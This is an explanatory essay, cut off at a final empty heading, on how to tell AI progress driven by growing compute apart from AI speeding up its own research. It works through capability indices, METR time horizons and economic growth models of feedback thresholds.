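# Telling compute-driven AI acceleration apart from AI that speeds up its own development

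## What is AI acceleration, and what are its two possible sources?

AI acceleration is an increase in the rate at which artificial intelligence systems become more capable. It has two possible sources. The first is that developers use ever more computing power, or "compute", to build their systems. The second is that AI systems do part of the research that leads to their successors, so that each better system shortens the time needed to develop the next. Both can operate at once, and either can produce the same curve of capability over time. But they imply different futures, especially if the supply of compute stops growing.

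### From chips to a more capable model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. To set those values, the developer runs a training procedure over a huge body of text and other data. After each batch, the procedure adjusts the values so that the network's predictions improve slightly. With more compute, a developer can train a larger network or train it on more data, and either tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers work out the procedure, including the design of the network, the selection of data, and the exercises for the later stages of training. A better procedure produces a stronger model from the same chips.

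AI developers use chips in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs researchers use to find out which ideas work. Inference compute runs finished models for paying customers and for the developer's own staff, who use them to write code and analyse results. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. They found no public data on how much inference compute goes into research.

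The same economists define algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, so by this measure A rose 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. A developer who used ten times GPT-2's training compute in 2026 would therefore have 7,000 times its effective compute, with a factor of 10 from chips and 700 from research.

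### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Acceleration here means a rising growth rate. A quantity's growth rate is its change over a period as a proportion of its size at the start. The series 1, 2, 6, 24 accelerates because it doubles, then triples, then quadruples. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 grows by 100% at every step, so its growth rate is constant, even though its absolute gains get bigger and it curves upward on an ordinary chart. Likewise, effective compute could multiply by ten every year without accelerating.

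On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples cover equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate therefore appears as a straight line, which bends upward if growth accelerates.

Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory had to quadruple its research effort to double its rate of discovery, the elasticity of discovery with respect to effort would be one half, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

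### Two channels

In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and growth in either can raise capability. People and AI systems together improve algorithmic efficiency.

Compute can grow for reasons outside the research process, for instance because investors pay for more chips. Larger training runs then give better models even if no AI system contributes anything to research. This is exogenous compute growth. Alternatively, a better model helps researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms give a still better model, and the cycle repeats. This is endogenous feedback, and it can operate on a fixed stock of chips. (Better models also earn revenue that buys more chips, so the border between the two is less clean than the definitions suggest.)

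One equation holds both channels:

dI/dt = a(t) · I^p

Here I is the level of AI, dI/dt is how fast that level rises, and a(t) represents all outside inputs, including compute. The feedback exponent, p, measures how strongly the current level of AI affects the speed of further progress. If p is greater than 1, growth accelerates even when the outside inputs stay constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

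Many people call the feedback channel "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that has caused much confusion. Researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, sorted its uses in a note on the economists' paper. Some people, including Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, use it to mean a system that improves itself without human involvement. AI development can fit one of these definitions without fitting another. A laboratory might automate all of its research and still see progress slow, because the remaining discoveries get harder to find faster than its AI researchers get better at finding them. Feedback might also speed up progress while people still do much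 of the work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term because its meanings differ in this way.

### Two instruments for measuring capability

Capability has no natural unit, so any claim about acceleration rests on a constructed one. Two such measures dominate the debate.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve,

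score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. In this way two models can share a scale although they never took the same test. The zero and the unit are arbitrary: Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences carry meaning, and Epoch AI holds that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim leans on the assumed S-curve. A differently shaped curve would stretch some stretches of the scale and squeeze others.

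The other measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It describes task difficulty, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as how long a model can work alone.

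Time horizons have a real zero and a unit that is easy to understand, but they are noisy and depend on the choice of tasks. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, a METR researcher put the horizon for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks (METR, 2026). Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers make the measure almost meaningless. His complaint about realism is fair, and METR concedes much of it. It is a stronger reason to doubt a literal reading of "12 hours" than to doubt comparisons between models on the same tasks.

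The tasks have also become too easy, and by May 2026 METR regarded any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A model can thus improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check and still lack some of the judgement that research needs.

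### Whether the curve bends depends on the vertical axis

ECI and time horizon give very different impressions of the same history. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Time horizons on an ordinary chart shoot upward. Yet the measures largely agree about the models. Ho and colleagues could predict time horizons well from their capability scores with the formula

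time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is on their original scale, before the conversion to ECI points. In this formula each fixed addition to C multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. When the index launched, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling.

Four well-known models show what this does to a claim of acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Epoch AI's scores for them are 126.2, 142.7, 150.0 and 155.0. Simple arithmetic then gives three versions of the pace:

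| Step | ECI points per month | Minutes of time horizon added per month | Months per doubling of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 0.8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 1.0 | 18 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | 90 | 3.0 |

The pace of progress hardly changes when measured in ECI points. Measured in minutes of METR's time horizon, it rises about fiftyfold, and progress in the six months after GPT-5 is three times all the progress before. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, the pace increases clearly after o1 and slightly after GPT-5. The slight increase is doubtful because METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value were 5 hours, the last doubling time would be about eight months.

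None of the columns is the correct one. A growth rate needs a true zero, which ECI lacks, so for ECI "acceleration" can only mean that the line gets steeper. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of ECI, so a straight line in ECI counts as constant growth. The feedback exponent p also depends on the scale, so the two have to be reported together. With constant outside inputs, a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals corresponds to p = 1, while the same progress measured as a straight line in ECI corresponds to p = 0.

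Neither instrument measures the speed of AI research. As the METR researcher points out, doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing the remaining work by hand.

### What hangs on the difference

Suppose compute stops growing because power, money or political support runs out. If outside compute was the main cause of progress, progress would slow. It would then depend on human researchers working with a fixed stock of chips, and in other industries steady progress has required ever more research effort. Weak feedback from AI speeding up its own development would reduce the slowdown, while strong enough feedback would keep the growth rate rising without new chips.

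Even then, the algorithms might need more compute to raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min takes the smaller value. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this. Still, the economists accept evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, so capability could stall in this way if compute stopped growing.

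Forecasts also depend on the source of the acceleration. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate the economists cite. Five more years at that pace would make training runs 1,000 to 3,000 times as large as today's, so a compute-driven trend can last only as long as someone can build and power the machines they require. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that the jump seen in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's unusually strong model of spring 2026, may have come from an increase in training compute that the company cannot sustain. Feedback, by contrast, could speed progress up further, but by how much is uncertain. According to the METR researcher, changing a single assumption in the AI Futures Project's widely read forecasting model, about how sharply time horizons will bend upward, can move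 the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

The two sources of acceleration would also have to be slowed in different ways. Limits on chip purchases or data centres directly slow compute growth. Local opposition already has some of that effect, and Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026. A strong feedback loop could continue in existing data centres, so to slow it, a government or company would have to restrict the use of AI systems as researchers or the compute available to them for experiments. A cap on compute might still slow both sources if AI researchers need ever more experiments to make progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

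## How can more compute make progress speed up with no feedback at all?

A laboratory's capability curve can bend upward as its supply of chips grows, even if people do all the research without help from AI. The laboratory may start to multiply its compute faster than before. It may put growing amounts of compute into experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It may find a new use for compute and scale that use up from almost nothing. Or progress may be steady, and only the measuring scale makes later gains look larger.

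Growth rates below are in natural-log units per year, which makes these cases easier to compare. A quantity that triples in a year gains ln 3, or about 1.10 units, and one that grows tenfold gains about 2.30. In these units, the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithmic efficiency. If either rate rises while the other holds steady, effective compute grows faster.

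### Compute growth steps up

Compute growth accelerates only if a developer multiplies its training compute by a larger factor per year than before, say fivefold instead of threefold. A single oversized training run raises the level of compute once, and growth then returns to its old rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate how much faster effective compute would have to grow to explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one log unit of training compute goes with about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that a log unit of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. Dividing the two rates by 6.5 gives 1.23 log units of effective compute a year before the break and 2.31 after it, or growth of about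 3.4-fold and then tenfold a year. The difference of 1.08 log units means that an extra factor of 2.9 each year would account for the whole change of pace. This calculation illustrates the size of the step required, but doesn't show whether it took place.

The figure of 6.5 probably also makes the step look too small. It comes from a regression across many models, and models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so some of the gain attributed to compute came from research. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within families that each share one training recipe. In the three families with enough data, all Meta's Llama models, the average gain was 0.168 per log unit of compute on their original capability scale. On that scale, the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year at the same break in April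 2024. The extra 0.337 would take two more log units of effective compute a year, or a factor of about seven. Calculated separately for each family, the factor ranges from 5 to 17.

Part of such a break could also be noise. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it reported one 38% of the time on average.

Larger training runs may also make algorithmic progress look faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better methods for the main stage of training cut the compute needed 1.5-fold a year in small runs but 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. A developer that scales up could then record faster algorithmic progress simply because its runs had reached the size at which new methods save more compute.

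### Experiments pay off with a delay

Compute also buys experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which experimental compute, E, is the only input that drives algorithmic efficiency, A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much faster discoveries come when experimental compute grows. The positive exponent β sets how much harder further proportional gains become as A rises. The equation has no term for AI labour.

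The simplest case sets both exponents to 1, so that the existing level of A neither helps nor hinders new discoveries:

dA/dt = E(t)

Suppose A starts at 1, E starts at 0.5, and E triples every year. Tripling is close to the real pace, since the world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Adding up the discoveries gives A(t) = 1 + 0.5 × (3^t − 1) / ln 3, and the growth rate of A is E divided by A.

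| Years elapsed | E | A | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.64 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.83 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 121.5 | 111.14 | 1.09 |

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, nearly doubles in two years, even though compute grows at a constant rate and the feedback exponent is zero. At the start, most of A comes from earlier research, and new discoveries are small by comparison. As experiments multiply, recent discoveries eventually make up nearly all of A. A then triples each year, as its input does, so its growth rate levels off at ln 3, or about 1.10.

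Holding compute fixed shows how this differs from self-sustaining acceleration. If E stays at 4.5 after the second year, discoveries keep arriving at the same absolute rate, but each year's discoveries are a smaller proportion of the growing stock. The growth rate therefore falls from 0.97 to 0.49 within a year and to 0.33 the year after.

The general rule follows from the equation of Whitfill and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relation for research effort as a whole. Writing g for a growth rate,

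d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_E − β · g_A.

So algorithmic progress accelerates when g_A is below (λ/β) · g_E and slows when it is above, until g_A settles at that value. In the example, the remaining gap eventually halves about every seven and a half months. Whitfill and colleagues also put the half-life "on the order of months", so they ignore the transition and use only the steady rate. Real laboratories also need time to install chips, train a model and release it, so the effect would take longer to appear in a capability curve than the calculation suggests.

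A transition this short cannot explain an acceleration many years into steady compute growth. Something must first have pushed algorithmic progress below its steady rate, and the obvious candidate is a recent step up in compute growth. In the settled example, training compute, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple yearly. If both kinds of compute switch to ninefold yearly growth, the growth of effective compute jumps at once from 2.20 to 3.30, because training runs grow faster. It then climbs to about 3.85 after six months and 4.17 after a year, approaching 4.39, as the extra experiments improve algorithms. An observer who knew that compute growth had settled at its new pace would still see progress accelerate for another year, and might well attribute this to AI speeding up its own development.

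By the same arithmetic, the step in the ECI example needs less extra compute growth. When λ/β is 1, each additional log unit of yearly compute growth eventually produces one more log unit of algorithmic growth. Only 0.54 of the extra 1.08 log units of effective compute would then have to come from compute itself, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. With the same-recipe slope of Ho and colleagues, the factor would be about 2.7.

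How far this result applies depends on whether experimental compute is the main constraint on research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is, partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, and growth in their numbers can have the same effect as growth in compute. Under rough estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler version. The link between compute growth and the pace of progress therefore holds under a fairly large change to the model, but it might not hold if AI labour had a major role.

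### A new use of compute starts from almost nothing

Total training compute can grow steadily while the compute used for one stage of training grows much faster. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pre-training. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, they add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to good solutions. When this second stage was new, it used so little compute that a developer could scale it up very quickly.

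Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates how little compute early models used for reasoning training, the stage that follows pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, this stage took roughly 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was below 1%. OpenAI published no absolute figures, but it said it trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, almost certainly meaning compute for this stage, and o3 came out only four months after o1. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that the industry was at a "crossover point", where raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

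Growth of that kind has to end once the new stage is no longer small. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pre-training quadruples every year. Reinforcement learning catches up after ten months, having grown about 300-fold. By then, total training compute is only twice what it would have been without reinforcement learning, so someone who tracked only the total would notice little of this growth in a major input to capability.

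Reinforcement learning could speed up capability growth even if scaling its compute helped far less than scaling ordinary training compute. Compute that grows tenfold every four months grows by 6.9 natural-log units a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each unit of training compute in general adds 6.5 ECI points. If each unit of reinforcement learning compute added just one point, a figure invented for illustration, it would add about 7 points a year and raise the overall pace from 8 points a year to 15. After the catch-up, reinforcement learning compute would grow fourfold a year, like other training compute, and its contribution would drop to 1.4 points a year. OpenAI's charts show scores in a mathematics competition rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reasoning compute, but Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study of how the gains scale.

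This mechanism therefore predicts a temporary acceleration. Epoch AI expected the convergence "perhaps within a year" if the jump from o1 to o3 set the pattern, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. It also named two ways the prediction could fail. Developers might run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips. Or better data and algorithms, more than compute, might have produced most of the gains, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after the scale-up ended. Epoch AI has since found that the ECI frontier has advanced linearly at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One short burst of catch-up growth therefore cannot explain all of the faster trend.

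Long reasoning at the time of use follows similar arithmetic. A model that used to answer in a few hundred words can first write tens of thousands of words of intermediate steps, and a developer can make this reasoning a hundred times longer while it is still cheap. Counts of training compute don't include this inference compute. Unlike a training run, it has to be paid for again with every question, so it reaches its limit when users no longer find a better answer worth the price and the wait.

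### The scale stretches equal gains

The published measure of capability can accelerate even when effective compute grows at a constant rate, as scores on single benchmarks routinely do. Suppose a test's scores follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assume, with a slope of 1, and a developer's models improve by one unit of capability a year, starting five units below the test's difficulty. The models' yearly scores are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. The yearly gain grows from about 1 percentage point to 23, then shrinks after the score passes 50%.

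ECI is largely meant to correct this distortion, though the gaps between its scores depend on the assumed curve. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not add as much intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay also says that the benchmarks themselves depend heavily on the models of their day.

A bend in the measure can therefore have two origins. If M is the measure and x the logarithm of effective compute, then

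d²M/dt² = M′(x) · d²x/dt² + M″(x) · (dx/dt)².

The first term is real acceleration in effective compute. The second comes from the measure's scale, and is positive if each additional log unit of effective compute raises the measure by more than the previous one. When effective compute grows steadily, the first term is zero, so any curvature comes from the scale.

For ECI, the second term seems to be small. Ho and colleagues' method used no information about training compute, yet the capabilities it estimated still rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is good evidence against gross stretching, but it is weaker than it looks because the models differ in algorithms as well as size.

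Whitfill and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of compute on time horizons. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method stays the same while compute varies. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The logarithm of the time horizon rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute across about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

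Where the line wasn't straight, it flattened at the top. If that is typical, counting doublings of the time horizon slightly understates acceleration in effective compute, whereas this mechanism requires the count to overstate it. Two families of openly released models are weak evidence about today's frontier, but they show no sign that the scale stretches later gains.

The two measures also give different sizes for the 2024 break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in ECI but 40% in the METR time horizon, where the break comes six months later. If the formula linking the two measures held exactly, their proportional accelerations would match, so some of the difference must come from noise or from the measures themselves. A calculation of feedback strength that used either figure would include that error.

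### Can steady compute growth tip progress into an explosion?

A software-only intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. People who think this possible sometimes add that the real stock of chips is growing exponentially, which must make an explosion likelier still. A short proof seems to refute them. With F for effective compute and T for training compute:

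F = A · T

ln F = ln A + ln T

g_F = g_A + g_T

dg_F/dt = dg_A/dt + dg_T/dt

F grows faster than exponentially when dg_F/dt is above zero. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, g_T is constant and dg_T/dt is zero. Compute then drops out of the last line, and F accelerates only if A does. Compute growth still adds to F's growth rate, but it cannot make that rate rise over time. For example, if compute triples and efficiency doubles every year, effective compute grows sixfold every year.

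The algebra is correct, and the conclusion follows when algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at a constant rate. But it is a mistake to read the last line as if g_A didn't depend on compute. In the worked example, compute grows at a constant rate of 1.10, but g_A rises from 0.50 to 0.79 and then 0.97 because the experiments run on that compute. If training compute grows at the same rate, the growth rate of effective compute rises from 1.60 to 1.88 and then 2.07. Progress is therefore faster than exponential for several years, with steady compute growth and no feedback from AI.

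That transition levels off at 2.20, however, and never becomes an explosion. To see whether steady compute growth could matter more once AI does contribute, add feedback to the example:

dA/dt = E · A^p

d(ln g_A)/dt = g_E − (1 − p) · g_A

If p is above 1, the growth rate rises even when E is constant, and growing compute only makes the explosion happen sooner. If p is below 1, the growth rate settles at g_E / (1 − p), no matter how fast compute steadily grows. Compute growth determines whether the growth rate stays constant or rises without limit only when p is exactly 1. Davidson and colleagues describe the same dividing line in terms of returns to scale, so the proof's conclusion holds, at least on where the line falls.

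The definition of an explosion is a poor guide to what would happen just below its threshold. Take p = 0.9 and a starting growth rate of 0.50. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate falls to 0.43 after three years. If experimental compute triples yearly, the rate instead rises to 1.4, 3.3 and 6.2 in successive years, and by the third year algorithmic efficiency is growing almost 500-fold a year. The rate would eventually level off at 11. This is not strictly an explosion, but the distinction would hardly matter to people living through it.

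The proof also assumes that p is fixed, but it may not be. If AI researchers need experiments to test their ideas and the stock of chips is fixed, more and more of them would compete for the same machines, and each improvement in their abilities would speed up research by less. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the bottlenecks that could weaken the loop in this way. A growing supply of chips would then help keep p from falling, and could determine whether it stays above 1 for long enough to matter.

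## Why does a capability curve not reveal the strength of the feedback?

A record of capability over time, however long and precise, is consistent with any value of the feedback exponent. In the equation dI/dt = a(t) · I^p, the speed of progress depends on both the outside inputs a(t) and the exponent p, but the record contains only capability I. Estimating p therefore requires either separate evidence about a(t) or an assumption about it.

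### Every exponent fits every curve

Take any smooth curve I(t) that is positive and always rising, and choose any number for p. Then define the outside inputs as

a(t) = (dI/dt) / I^p.

Substituting this back into the equation cancels I^p, so the equation reproduces the curve exactly. Because dI/dt and I^p are both positive, a(t) is also positive, which makes it a possible history of outside inputs. The argument works for a curve of any shape. Better benchmarks and more frequent measurements would make the curve more accurate but would not narrow the range of exponents.

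The choice of exponent matters most when the curve looks explosive. Consider

I(t) = 1 / (T − t),

which goes to infinity at date T. If T is ten years away, I starts at 0.1, reaches 0.2 after five years and 0.5 after eight. Its slope is 1/(T − t)², which equals I². The curve therefore fits p = 2 with constant inputs, but it fits weaker feedback equally well if the inputs grow:

| Exponent p | Outside inputs a(t) | Growth of a(t) over the first eight years |
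|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 / (T − t) | 5-fold |
| 0 | 1 / (T − t)² | 25-fold |

If p = 0, AI contributes nothing to its own development, and outside inputs produce the whole curve. A 25-fold rise over eight years averages about 50% a year, which is modest compared with the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. The inputs would have to grow faster and faster, but we can't tell from the capability record whether they did.

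Now freeze the outside inputs after eight years. They stay at 1, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the exponent, and the futures separate:

| Time since the freeze | I if p = 2 | I if p = 1 | I if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 18 months | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 23 months | 12.00 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 2 years | infinite | 1.36 | 1.00 |

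Capability still goes to infinity on the original date if p = 2, but it grows exponentially if p = 1 and linearly if p = 0. Even after a complete freeze, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 7% for the first six months, so noise in the measurements could easily hide the difference.

### What the slope can show

One might try to estimate p by plotting the logarithm of the speed of progress against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test of this kind, in which a slope significantly above 1 would count as evidence of runaway feedback.

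If outside inputs change, however, the slope is not p. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating gives

measured slope = p + g_a / g_I,

where g_a is the growth rate of the outside inputs and g_I that of capability. In the example the slope is always 2, which comes from 2 + 0, 1 + 1 or 0 + 2. The test would therefore report runaway feedback in a world with no feedback at all.

Jafari and colleagues propose a second estimate, based on data on compute, energy and training data. This requires knowing how progress responds to each input while capability and the other inputs stay fixed. Historical data rarely allow this comparison, because the inputs have all grown together.

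When outside inputs are growing, the slope overstates p, so it does give an upper limit. A slope below 1 means that p is also below 1, but if the slope is above 1, p could be above or below 1.

Economists used similar reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In many growth models of the early 1990s, a constant research workforce was enough for steady exponential growth in technology, and a larger workforce meant faster growth. Those models had p = 1 in the notation used here. But the research workforce in rich countries had expanded for decades with no matching rise in growth, so Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected the prediction and changed the model. Steady growth gives a slope of 1, but p must be below 1 if that growth requires ever more researchers. Jones could draw this conclusion because economists had data on researchers as well as on growth.

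Even good data on inputs may not be enough, because we also don't know how strongly those inputs affect progress. Suppose a(t) is proportional to E^λ, where E is experimental compute and λ measures how strongly progress responds to it. If E and I both triple every year, the slope formula becomes 1 = p + λ. Both histories fit p = 0 with λ = 1 perfectly, but they fit p = 0.9 with λ = 0.1 equally well. If compute then stopped growing, capability would rise about 4-fold over the next three years in the first case and 17-fold in the second. If compute kept tripling, capability would rise 27-fold in either case. A long period of steady growth therefore reveals very little about p, and a change in the pace of compute growth would reveal much more.

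### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Jones's model provides the simplest version of the threshold. With A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

This has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation, with researchers in place of experimental compute and δ for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows unless the research workforce keeps growing. In *Growth* (1998), a review of such models, Jones distinguished those in which population size affects the long-run growth rate from those in which it affects only the level of income. When p is below 1, a one-time doubling of researchers speeds up discovery, but growth eventually returns to its old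 rate.

AI researchers change the exponent because better algorithms can supply more of them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the case in which AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is then K · A, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers and A is their efficiency. Replacing L with K · A gives

dA/dt = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

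The exponent p has risen by λ, and it exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 0.5 when people do the research and 1.1 when AI does all of it. Discoveries become harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues also cover the stages in between, when AI does only part of the work. Three elasticities determine their threshold:

- s is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, with AI capability held fixed.
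- u is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery.
- c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if s + u · c is greater than 1. If s is 0.5, u is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows once outside inputs stop growing. If AI becomes more useful in research and u rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

The economists stress that these elasticities can change as AI improves, so crossing the threshold may produce only a "growth spurt". In one of their examples, training requires two processes that both use compute, and AI can help with only one. If each uses half the compute, reducing one to zero only halves the total. AI could speed up research dramatically for a time before the process it cannot improve limits further gains.

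The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev approaches the same boundary through an idea that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. In his model, a gain in AI research capability makes later research more productive, but it also moves research into harder territory. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines

R = G / H,

where G is the recursive gain and H the hardening of the research frontier. G counts only the improvements that survive testing and make their way into a successor system. If R is above 1, a small advance leads to a larger one in later development cycles. If R is below 1, its effect dies away.

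Burtsev measures capability by x, the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. This makes it easy to connect his model to the feedback exponent. With x = ln I, the original equation becomes

dx/dt = a(t) · e^((p−1)x).

If G and H stay constant and feedback is immediate, Burtsev's equation becomes

dx/dt = r(t) · e^((G−H)x),

where r(t) represents the outside inputs. The two match if p − 1 = G − H. The exponent is therefore above 1 exactly when gain exceeds hardening, or when R is above 1. The other models fit the same pattern:

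| Model | Gain G | Hardening H | Condition for p above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, human researchers | 0 | β | never, if β is positive |
| Jones, AI researchers | λ | β | λ > β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | u · c | 1 − s | s + u · c > 1 |

R and p give the same threshold but contain different information. A gain of 0.2 with hardening of 0.1 gives R = 2, while a gain of 2.0 with hardening of 1.9 gives R = 1.05. In both cases p is 1.1. So even if researchers could measure p exactly by freezing all outside inputs, they would need separate evidence to tell strong feedback in a difficult field from weak feedback in an easy one.

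Adding compute or staff does not change R in Burtsev's basic model, because it speeds up the gains from feedback and the hardening of the frontier in equal proportion. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence for a feedback loop above the threshold. Burtsev allows that compute could change R indirectly, for instance by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas its AI systems produce.

A measurement confined to one company could also miss the threshold. Two companies might each have R = 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools, which would make their combined reproduction number 1.1. Burtsev shows in general that an industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below.

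### Crossing the threshold may change little at first

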